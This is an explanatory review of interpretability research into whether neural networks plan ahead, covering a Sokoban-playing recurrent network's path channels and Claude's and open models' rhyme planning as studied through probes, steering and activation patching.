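Bush and colleagues read the plan at every tick and could watch it form. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they met. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it is efficient because each half covers only part of the distance. The network also revised its plans. In one level it first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box, but within a few ticks it replaced this with a longer route. In others it planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one.

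Bush and colleagues also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found another way in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall, opening a shorter route, the network switched to it in three out of five. They suggest the network may treat some routes as finished.

All these examples come from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see. The examples show that the network revises its plans, but not how often it does so in ordinary play or how reliably revision works. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the network never stops trying to put two boxes on one target. They define search as generating several plans, scoring them and picking the best. They looked for signs of this in the network, found no representation of the value of competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search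 in this sense.

### Channels that hold the route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the same kind of network and found that they didn't need probes to read its plan. Single channels already held it. A high value at a square in a "box down" channel, for example, means that the player will push a box down from that square. They inspected all 96 channels by hand:

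| Type of channel | Number |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Future steps of the player in one direction | 10 |
| Several directions combined | 29 |
| The player's next move | 8 |
| Locations of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three types are called path channels. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover later steps. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push until the player has made the first, and then the second push moves to a short-term channel.

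To test the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 random path channels, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

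They also edited the channels to change the player's next move, and succeeded in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the player channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. The improvement is within the margin of error for boxes but large for the player's steps. The researchers' explanation is that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, and editing those has no useful effect.

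### Building a route on a small grid

A small invented level shows how the network's weights turn a board into a route. The edges are walls, and the player can walk around the box.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | | |
| **B** | | box | | |
| **C** | | | wall | |
| **D** | | | | target |

The box can reach D4 in four pushes, either down, down, right, right or right, right, down, down. In a simplified version of the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the network first marks pushes next to the box and the target, then extends them:

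| Stage | From the box | From the target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | B2 down, B2 right | D3 right, C4 down |
| First extension | C2 down, B3 right | D2 right, B4 down |

The entries in the first row come from kernels that respond to the picture of the board. The box on B2 might go down or right, and a box can enter D4 only if it is pushed right from D3 or down from C4.

Extension kernels produce the second row. Pushing the box down from B2 moves it to C2, so a forward kernel copies the value in the "box down" channel from B2 to C2. A backward kernel works in the opposite direction. A box that goes right from D3 may have reached D3 by a push to the right from D2, so the kernel copies the value from D3 to D2. These kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, although nobody gave the network a model of the game.

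Both routes are now complete. The push down from C2 takes the box to D2, where a push right is already marked, and the push right from B3 takes it to B4, where a push down is marked. At such corners, other kernels pass activation from one direction's channels to another's. These kernels are weaker than the straight ones, so the network tends to extend a route in a straight line until something stops it.

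Walls, targets and boxes stop a path from extending into their squares by adding negative values to the path channels. Here, these values prevent a push right from C2 into the wall on C3 and a push down from D2 off the board.

The box on B2 still has two marked pushes, and the player can make only one. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, while each one reinforces itself. With invented weights, one round of this might be:

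new down = 1.5 × down − 0.5 × right

new right = 1.5 × right − 0.5 × down

If "down" starts slightly ahead, the gap doubles every round:

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.35 | −0.25 |

The extension kernels then spread the result along each route, strengthening the winning route and erasing the losing one. In the real network, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right", which can break a tie.

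Now suppose that C4 is also a wall. A box pushed right gets stuck at B4, with walls to the right and below. The negative values there spread back to B3 and then to B2 through the same backward kernel that normally extends routes from a target. The push right from B2 is then no longer favored, and only the other route remains. On the original grid, the edge beside B4 also produced a negative value for pushing right, but the marked push down from B4 outweighed it.

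To turn the route into a move, the network copies the planned pushes into the player channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. These channels also extend a path from the player to that square. Four channels then pick out the next step at the player's position, and four more spread it across the whole board so the output stage can use it. After each move, the new picture of the board cancels the completed part of the route.

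### Testing the steps

There is no external answer to compare this procedure with, so Taufeeque and colleagues checked it by predicting what would happen if they interfered with particular steps. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the connections through which the "down" and "right" channels inhibit each other. Both routes then stayed active, as predicted.

The test for dead ends used cases from 512 levels in which a planned push had suddenly lost more than half its activation beside a square with a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, which is good evidence that negative values remove bad routes. It prevented the loss in only 48.9% of cases in the short-term channels, but negative values there also come from the competition between directions, so the test mixes two mechanisms.

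Nothing in the mechanism measures length, so another prediction is that the network should prefer a short route only because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers gave the network a head start on two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When both routes stopped two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. This was only one handmade level, but a network that compared the lengths of finished plans would have chosen the shorter route both times.

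The mechanism also explains why the network had earlier failed on long corridors. To test the network on larger levels, Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024 replaced its output stage, which fits only one size of board, with probes for the next move. The network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both dimensions, some with three to four times the area. But it failed on long zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 × 16, however much thinking time it had. Their 2025 analysis found that the activation fades as a route gets longer, because the kernels had only needed to cover short distances. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. Larger factors could trap the plan in a loop.

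### How much of the network this explains

The account covers the main path from the board to the move, but it leaves 21 channels, more than a fifth of the total, without a label. Even for the box channels, values from a simple formula based on the board and the future moves had a correlation of only 0.66 with the real activations. For the player channels, the correlation was 0.51. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because the formula leaves out routes that the network considers and rejects.

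They also list behaviour they can't explain. The player sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, then returns to the first, which saves walking. Their account doesn't explain what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change which route the network chooses. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions.

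### Why the procedure is easier to find here

Much of the progress is due to the architecture. Every channel has the shape of the board, so a researcher can look at one and see a route. Each kernel does the same thing at every square, so one explanation covers the whole board and every level. Leela's attention heads, by contrast, can connect any two squares, with strengths that depend on the position. DRC also reuses its layers at every tick and keeps the results, so researchers can watch the plan develop step by step.

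Sokoban itself also helps, because a push affects only neighbouring squares, which a 3 × 3 kernel can represent directly. In chess, by contrast, a single move can open a line across the whole board.

Finally, the network keeps many of its concepts in single channels. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on it and compared the resulting features with the true future moves. The features for the player's actions scored 5.9 points lower on average than the network's own channels. Few networks store concepts this conveniently, so success here doesn't show that the same approach would work on a transformer.

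Having a plan doesn't seem to depend on DRC's particular design. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a network of stacked layers, and a probe read its planned pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%. The ResNet keeps nothing between moves, so it works out the whole plan again for every move, mostly in its early and middle layers. Each of those layers has its own weights, so the network has no single repeated step to decipher, and the kernels found in DRC don't explain how it arrives at its plan.

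## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Writing a rhyming couplet is rather like solving a Sokoban puzzle, because the second line has to make sense and also end with a sound fixed by the first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, sometimes represents possible rhymes before it starts the second line. These representations affect the words it writes before the rhyme.

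### Two ways to write a couplet

A language model learns to predict the next token, so it might improvise the second line of a rhyming couplet, choosing a last word that fits the meaning and the rhyme only when it reaches the end. Or it might plan, choosing one or more possible last words before it starts the line and then writing toward one of them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the researchers expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model didn't plan.

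A transformer can plan in this sense because its attention heads can draw on any earlier token, including the newline between the two lines, each time it writes a word. At the newline, the model only has to predict the first word of the second line. Information about that line's last word is of little use for this prediction, but it could help with every word that follows.

### Tracing a word back through the network

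The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to find out which activations led to the last word. An ordinary transcoder approximates a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Only about a hundred features are active on a given token.

Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model", which is easier to interpret but only approximates the original. In the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested a replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer language model. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time on prompts where the original was right but not very confident.

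For a single prompt, the researchers close this gap in two ways. They add error terms, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce at each layer and token. They also copy the attention patterns, which set how much each token reads from every other, and hold them fixed, along with some scaling factors. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another becomes simple arithmetic:

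contribution of A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B

input to B = sum of the contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms

An attribution graph traces the contributions to one output word backwards through the model, leaving out the minor ones. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "rabbit" might receive 1.2 from a feature on the newline, 0.5 from features on the word "starving" and 0.3 from error terms. The newline feature would then account for 60% of the "rabbit" feature's input, and the 15% from error terms would be unexplained.

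Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why an attention head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph attributes the model's answer, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show the step in which a head finds the word that followed "Aunt" the first time.

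### "Rabbit" on the newline

The prompt contained a request for a rhyming couplet and the couplet's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

If the model had improvised, the graph for "rabbit" should have shown features for rhyme and features for meaning coming together at the end of the line. Instead, the researchers traced an important part of the computation to the newline:

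1. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhyming with sounds such as "it" and "eet".
2. These activate features for candidate words on the newline, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The candidates contribute to "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, which make the model more likely to write "rabbit".

The features on the newline are weak evidence of a plan by themselves. A carrot and the sound of "grab it" already suggest "rabbit", so a feature might respond to that association even if the model didn't use the feature until the end of the line. The contributions in the graph suggest that the model does use it earlier, but they describe the replacement model. The researchers therefore tested this by changing activations in Claude itself.

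### Changing the candidates

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features on the newline, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, the line ended in "green". Anthropic describes this line as sensible, though it no longer rhymed. The model built a different sentence around the new ending rather than just swapping the last word, which would have produced something like "a starving green". For each experiment, the researchers had the model write the whole line 500 times to estimate the probability of each last word.

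Suppressing "rabbit" gives evidence about the model's own plan, because it removes a word the model had itself activated on the newline, and the other candidate already active there takes its place. Injecting "green" shows that a word represented on the newline can determine how the line ends, even if the model would have had no reason to choose that word.

The researchers repeated the intervention at one token after another, each time suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". It changed the last word only when they applied it to the newline. The suppression probably explains little of this, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only on the newline. Adding "green" is more informative. If the "green" feature simply made "green" more likely as the next word, adding it should have worked best just before the last word, but it had no effect there. The newline is therefore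 a planning site, meaning that changing the activations there changes the planned outcome.

However, this test covers only one poem. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also points out that Lindsey and colleagues report neither the steering strength nor the new word's probability without steering. A different strength might have produced effects at other tokens. In Jacopin's own experiments on small open models, the best strength varied by a factor of 25.

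### The words before the rhyme

The model could represent "rabbit" at the newline but not use that representation until the end of the line. This would be forward planning, in which the representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also affects the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned word.

To test for backward planning, the researchers computed a second graph, for the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". The "rabbit" features on the newline also contributed to this word, promoting features that respond just before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a different transition that suited "habit", which would make little sense after "like a starving".

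This is the best evidence against improvisation, because a model that chose its rhyme only at the last word wouldn't be expected to change its earlier wording to fit that rhyme. The rewritten lines are also evidence against improvisation. But the detailed analysis covers only one intermediate word in one couplet, and because it holds attention patterns fixed, it doesn't explain why the model drew on the newline when it wrote "like".

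### Twenty-five more poems

Lindsey and colleagues also injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The second line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. They published four poems as examples of success, and these are the last words of their lines:

| First line | Second line, unedited | With "green" | With "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | night | green | rabbit |
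| fall | all | green | hare |
| delight | might | green | rabbit |
| Claude | flawed | green | rabbit |

Some of the new lines lead naturally to their endings. The first poem is about moonlight, and its edited versions end with a "meadow's verdant green" and "a lone white rabbit". Other new lines are strained, such as the one about a bot that "tried to be helpful and green". The line that ends in "hare" would fail a strict test for the word "rabbit", but it suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

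A random change to the activations would be very unlikely to make so many lines end with a particular word, so the effect is specific. It also extends beyond the carrot couplet. But all the unedited couplets in the table rhyme and none of the edited ones do, so the injected word overrode the rhyme the model would otherwise have kept. The 70% therefore measures how strongly a word injected at the newline affects the line, not how often Claude plans a rhyme without intervention.

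In unedited poems, the researchers found features for planned words about half the time. They suggest that in the other half, the transcoder may have no feature for the planned word, or the model may not always plan. To tell which explanation is right, they would need to know independently which lines the model had planned.

### What the text can confirm

Anyone can read the word the model wrote and use a pronouncing dictionary to confirm that it rhymes. Jacopin used the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which lists the sounds of English words, and grouped words whose sounds match from the last stressed vowel onwards. By this rule, "rabbit" rhymes with "habit". The first line of the couplet is harder to check because its rhyme, "grab it", spans two words. A program would have to treat them as a unit, since "it" alone doesn't match "rabbit".

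Neither check shows when the model chose the word, since it could write the same couplet with or without planning ahead. In Othello, by contrast, researchers can check a probe's reading at any point in the game by replaying the moves.

Suppose a tool finds "habit" on the newline, but the line ends in "rabbit". The tool may have failed, the model may have had both words as candidates, or the model may have planned "habit" and switched to "rabbit" while writing. The finished text is consistent with all three. A match between the tool's reading and the last word isn't conclusive either, because many people could guess "rabbit" from the first line.

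A test like the one on the Sokoban network would involve predicting the second line's last word from the newline's activations across many poems, then checking whether this works better than predicting it from the words of the first line. Better predictions would show that the newline's activations hold extra information about the last word, but not that the model uses it.

The claim that Claude plans therefore depends on the interventions. Readers can check their results by seeing whether a line ends in "green", but this confirms only the effect of the intervention. The plan is inferred from that effect.

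### The same couplet in a newer model

In May 2026, another Anthropic team tested the same couplet on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the newline mentioned "rabbit" repeatedly.

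The copy that writes the description might have worked out the rhyme itself, so the team edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at the newline in a single layer.

With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that it may matter more at another layer. The experiment supports the earlier finding with a different method, but gives less reason to think that the newline alone controls the rhyme.

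The description attributed a phrase about wearing a white jacket to the prompt, which anyone can see is false by reading the prompt. There is no comparable way to check the claim that the model planned to write "rabbit". *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company can't check such descriptions directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes.

### Selected successes and missing steps

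Lindsey and colleagues say they chose their case studies from among their successes. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and don't claim to know how common those mechanisms are. The couplet is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not that it usually does.

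To avoid reading too much into the graphs, the researchers named and grouped the features before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. However, Ameisen and colleagues call this kind of validation "very coarse". They usually alter several features at once, try several layers and use the layer with the largest effect. The technique also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so Lindsey and colleagues put more weight on changes in what the model writes.

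Changes in the text can show that the model uses the "rabbit" features, but they are much weaker evidence of how the model produces those features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a small model of logical operations whose true steps were known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output, and the usual penalty for having many active features encouraged this. The paper has only preliminary evidence of similar distortions in real language models, but the route from "it" to "rabbit" could well contain steps that the graph leaves out. The account also doesn't explain how the model chooses "rabbit" over "habit" when both are active.

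Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment to fill these gaps because Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights or the transcoder. They have instead looked for a similar planning site in open models, with mixed results.

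## Rhyme planning in open models: where the studies disagree

Studies of rhyme planning in models that anyone can download seem to reach conflicting conclusions. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, changed the rhyme of a couplet in all 23 models they tested and called this kind of planning universal. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, concluded that models with up to 14 billion parameters seldom build a line of verse around its rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that only one of 14 models relied on the newline between the lines, the planning site that Anthropic had reported in Claude. In April, Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reported replicating the planning site in two small models, but by September he had found that the newline had no effect on the rhyme in models of that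 size.

The number in a model's name below is its size in billions of parameters.

| Study | Models | Site changed | Intervention | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, 1B to 32B | Last word of the first line, or newline | Add the average difference between two rhymes | How often the new rhyme appears | Last word works in all; newline works strongly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
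| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | Weaken features for one sound, strengthen those for another | New rhyme, and whether earlier words suit it | Rhyme changes in larger models; earlier words suit it no better |
| Ma and Rui | 14 from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of the first line, or newline | Patch in activations from a poem with another rhyme | How often the other rhyme appears | Last word works in most; newline works only in Gemma 3 27B (63%) |
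| Jacopin, April | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Every token of the prompt | Suppress and inject transcoder features | Probability of the injected word | Peak at the last token before the rhyme |
| Jacopin, September | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Every token, then the newline alone | The same, plus patching in one model | The same, plus the rhymes of whole lines | Newline doesn't move the rhyme |

Most of these measurements are compatible. The studies changed different tokens, and they disagree about which effects deserve to be called a plan.

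### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as a plan only if it meets two conditions. It must lead the model to write a particular word beyond the next token (forward planning), and it must also shape the words before that word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would meet the forward planning condition. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation probably doesn't meet the backward planning condition.

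A probe can't establish either condition. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the prompt's last token predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. They replaced all the activations at that token with those from a second prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the second prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The words before the animal also showed little preparation for it, since "a small, curious" in "a small, curious fox" would suit many other animals.

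English articles provide a simple test of backward planning. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". Qwen-3 14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". The smaller models often get the answer right anyway. In a similar test with "is" and "are", they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", where the number is right but the verb is wrong.

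In Qwen-3 14B, features for the planned noun were active before the article and fed into features that promote "a" or "an". Setting the noun's features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases where a model had failed, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features did not have this effect. The interventions had little effect for nouns that take "a", perhaps because "a" is the default guess.

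A feature for "accountant" might also promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by holding all other features fixed, so that only direct influence remained. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through later features.

Maar and colleagues steered answers between pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", and the article ("an" or "a") shifted in the right direction in all 23 models. This is weaker evidence on its own, because the difference between questions about eyes and questions about hearts may already include a preference for "an". They ran a better control on Gemma 3 27B, using a question about how many keys are left if there were seven and four were lost, with an answer that began "Now there". Steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they wrote "is" into the prompt themselves,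 the model never followed it with "1". So the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb, although it seldom changed the number on the other questions.

These results are good evidence that open models can plan a word or two ahead. A couplet requires planning over a whole line.

### Changing the rhyme at the end of the first line

Maar and colleagues had Claude write 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes, and used 85 of them to calculate a model's average activations at a chosen token. To push a couplet from "-ing" to "-ight", they added this vector at one token and one layer:

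steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

After a first line ending with "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. The new rhyme appeared about as often as each model's normal rhyme, except in two models that rhyme poorly even without steering.

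The other methods gave similar results. Ma and Rui patched the last word's activations at all layers with those from a poem with another rhyme. The second line took the other rhyme 37% to 90% of the time in 12 of their 14 models, and failed to do so mostly in the two smallest Qwen models. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyming sound, and their larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. (Qwen-3 14B normally rhymes in about 60% of couplets.)

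None of this has to involve a plan. If someone edits the prompt so that the first line ends in "fear" instead of "fright", the model will probably write a different rhyme, but that isn't evidence of planning, since the model has read a different word. Changing the activations at "fright" may have the same effect. Steering at the last word usually worked best in the lower layers, and some of the successful patches that Ma and Rui print come from the first two or three layers, where the activations probably still represent mainly the word the model has just read.

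The model may therefore be choosing an ending, or at least a set of candidates, before it starts the second line. Or it may be storing the sound of the first line and selecting a matching word only when it reaches the end. Changing the last word of the first line would change the rhyme in both cases.

For the Qwen models, the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced mostly fit the second procedure. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads copy features for its sound, which make a rhyming word more likely. When Hanna and Ameisen activated the end-of-line features too early, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When they suppressed these features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on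 couplets they had previously rhymed every time.

Maar and colleagues count an effect at the last word as forward planning, because their definition requires only that the activations encode some property of the later word, and its sound is one. Ma and Rui describe the same effect as the model "conditioning" on the rhyme word, and look for planning at the newline. The two groups disagree about what to call the effect, but they agree about what happens to the rhyme when they change the last word.

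### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

If the model plans backward, the words before the rhyme should make it easier to reach. Maar and colleagues measure this by regeneration. In one of their examples, the first line ends in "brick" and the second is "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They delete the first line and the word "trick", then ask the model to continue from "And stood for years, enduring every". The model can no longer look back at "brick", so if it often supplies another "-ick" word, the remaining words must have made that sound likely:

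regeneration rate = completions with the original rhyme / all completions

The chance level is estimated from how often the other rhymes in the experiment turn up in the same place. All the models scored above chance, and larger ones and those trained to follow instructions generally scored higher. In lines written under steering, the new rhyme came back about as often as the original rhyme did in ordinary lines, so the steering had affected the rest of the line, not just its last word.

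However, a model could also score above chance through where it ends its lines. It could store the "-ick" rhyme and keep writing until it happened to reach a phrase that an "-ick" word would complete. Its lines would then tend to end where such a word fits, even though it hadn't written the earlier words to lead up to one. Steering it towards another rhyme would have the same effect for that rhyme. Comparing lines of fixed length would help to exclude this explanation.

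Hanna and Ameisen used a different test and got a mostly negative result. They steered a model towards a new rhyme and let it write the second line. Then they removed the last word from this line and from the line the model had written without steering, and had the steered model complete each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. It succeeded well under half the time, so more suitable wording could have raised the rate.

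In the 8B and 14B models, the steered lines diverged from the originals sooner than random sampling would explain. But the new words were no better suited to the new rhyme, so a change in the middle of a line isn't enough to establish backward planning.

Both tests include Qwen-3 8B and 14B, so their results could conflict, but they measure different things. One test deletes the first line, leaving the model with only the second line's wording. The test by Hanna and Ameisen keeps the first line and adds steering, so the wording may matter less. Their rule for finding rhyme features also misses many of them, which would weaken the steering. In addition, a line can make its rhyme somewhat more likely than chance without having been planned around it. Researchers would have to run both tests on the same lines to find out whether the results conflict.

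Both studies do find signs of preparation over the last few words. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of it to two attention heads. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally prefers "every trick", but steering towards "-ain" makes it prefer "sun and rain". The researchers measured how far the model's score for the first word of the new phrase exceeded its score for the first word of the old one. The difference was −2.60 without steering and 5.48 with it. When they patched in only the outputs that the two heads produce under steering, it was 4.61:

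share of the effect = (4.61 + 2.60) / (5.48 + 2.60) = 89%

The share ranged from 59% to 93% across the four couplets analysed. The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line.

Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in a small minority of Qwen's couplets. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They also injected such features while models continued ordinary prose. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and had wording adapted to it. So these models may do some backward planning, but they seem to plan a phrase rather than a line.

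### One model that relies on the newline

Changing the newline is a stricter test because it leaves the last word of the first line unchanged. If the rhyme still changes, the model must be using something it stored after reading that word.

Ma and Rui first used probes to predict the second line's rhyme word from the activations at the newline and at the first word after it. The newline stood out in the largest model of each family, which it wouldn't have if information about the rhyme just faded with distance from the first line or grew as the rhyme approached. In Gemma 3, the newline's advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. Probes on ordinary text could predict almost nothing eight tokens ahead, about the distance from the newline to the rhyme.

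Patching showed that most models don't use this information. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the newline at layer 33 gave the second line the other poem's rhyme 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%). Patching the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the newline began to work. Patching the newline at all layers at once gave the other poem's rhyme 67% of the time in this model and at most 7% in the other 13, including Llama 3.1 70B. The 7% may only reflect chance rhymes, since the comparison doesn't include a rate for unpatched poems.

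Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information to the newline. To isolate their contribution, Ma and Rui ran the original poem with only its last word's activations replaced, recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted them into an otherwise normal run of the original poem. The other rhyme appeared 57% of the time, which is 90% of the effect of patching the newline's entire state. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

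The experiment used only five pairs of poems, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The prompts contained the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the only outcome measured was the final rhyme. The result is therefore at most evidence of forward planning.

Maar and colleagues had found the same exception by steering. Steering at the newline had a strong effect in Gemma 3 27B and also in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Size alone can't explain this, since a 9B model relies on the newline and a 70B model doesn't. Tokenization can't fully explain it either. Gemma treats the comma and the newline as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and don't use the newline.

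### A stored sound or a planned word

Even in Gemma 3 27B, the newline might hold only a copy of the sound that the second line has to match. The five heads read from the last word of the first line, so copying its sound would be enough to produce the patching result. Anthropic made a stronger claim about Claude because it had found features for particular candidate words at the newline.

As Gemma 3 27B wrote the second line of a rhyme, Maar and colleagues blocked it from attending to the last word of the first line, the newline after it, or both. The model rhymed poorly when both were blocked but still rhymed well when only one was. The regeneration rate was highest when neither was blocked. The model can therefore rhyme using the newline without attending to the last word, which is consistent with the newline holding either a copy of the word's sound or a plan.

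Another experiment by Maar and colleagues could show whether the newline carries only a sound or something more specific. At the newline after a first line ending in "tight", they steered the model toward "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. If the newline held only a sound, this steering should make no difference. It changed the probability of a given word by up to 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and up to 50 in Gemma 3 27B. This is the best evidence that an open model's newline carries something more specific than a sound. But they document only one such prompt, and they calculated the steering vector from a handful of first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other. Lines that suggest "night" are probably about darkness, so the vector might have made "night" more likely by changing the poem's subject.

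### Small models and a corrected claim

Jacopin's April paper followed Anthropic's design more closely, using public cross-layer transcoders. In one poem given to Gemma 2 2B, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth broke off just before its last word. At each token of the prompt in turn, he suppressed features for the "-out" rhyme and injected one for "around". The probability of "around" stayed near zero except when he intervened at the last token, where it rose to 46%. He called this token the planning site.

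But the model predicts the next word from that token, so pushing the model towards "around" there can make it write "around" without any plan. In a correction added in July, Jacopin acknowledged that he had replicated the single sharp peak, but not its location at the newline.

Jacopin also withdrew readings that had seemed to show rhyme features active at that token. His code had given the transcoder the activations from after each MLP instead of the MLP's input. He reports in the September paper that, with the right input, three features whose activations had read as 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36 all read as zero. He identified the right input by checking how well the transcoder reproduced the MLP's output. The steering results didn't depend on the faulty readings.

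In the September paper, Jacopin injected random transcoder features instead of the chosen ones. Most of them also had their largest effect at the last token, each promoting its own particular word. The peak's location therefore reflects where any injected feature most directly influences the next word. Its height, however, did depend on the feature. Random features never raised a word's probability above 0.3%, compared with 48% and 85% for the chosen features in the two models where steering worked well.

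He then gave the models a whole line to plan by ending the prompt at the newline and intervening there. The models wrote 8,640 fourth lines across all conditions. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but it rarely changed the rhyme. For example, "Around the town, she went about" begins with the injected word but keeps the original rhyme. With steering, 38 lines ended in the injected rhyme, compared with 21 without it. But many of the 38 repeated the injected word or used it earlier in the line, and none remained once he excluded lines containing it.

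Features chosen because they promote a particular word might be the wrong ones for finding a plan. Jacopin therefore also patched the newline's entire state from one poem into another in Gemma 2 2B, a method that requires no transcoder. The poems were identical up to the newline except for the word that ended the third line. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The newline's activations differed between the poems, so they carried some information about the previous word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

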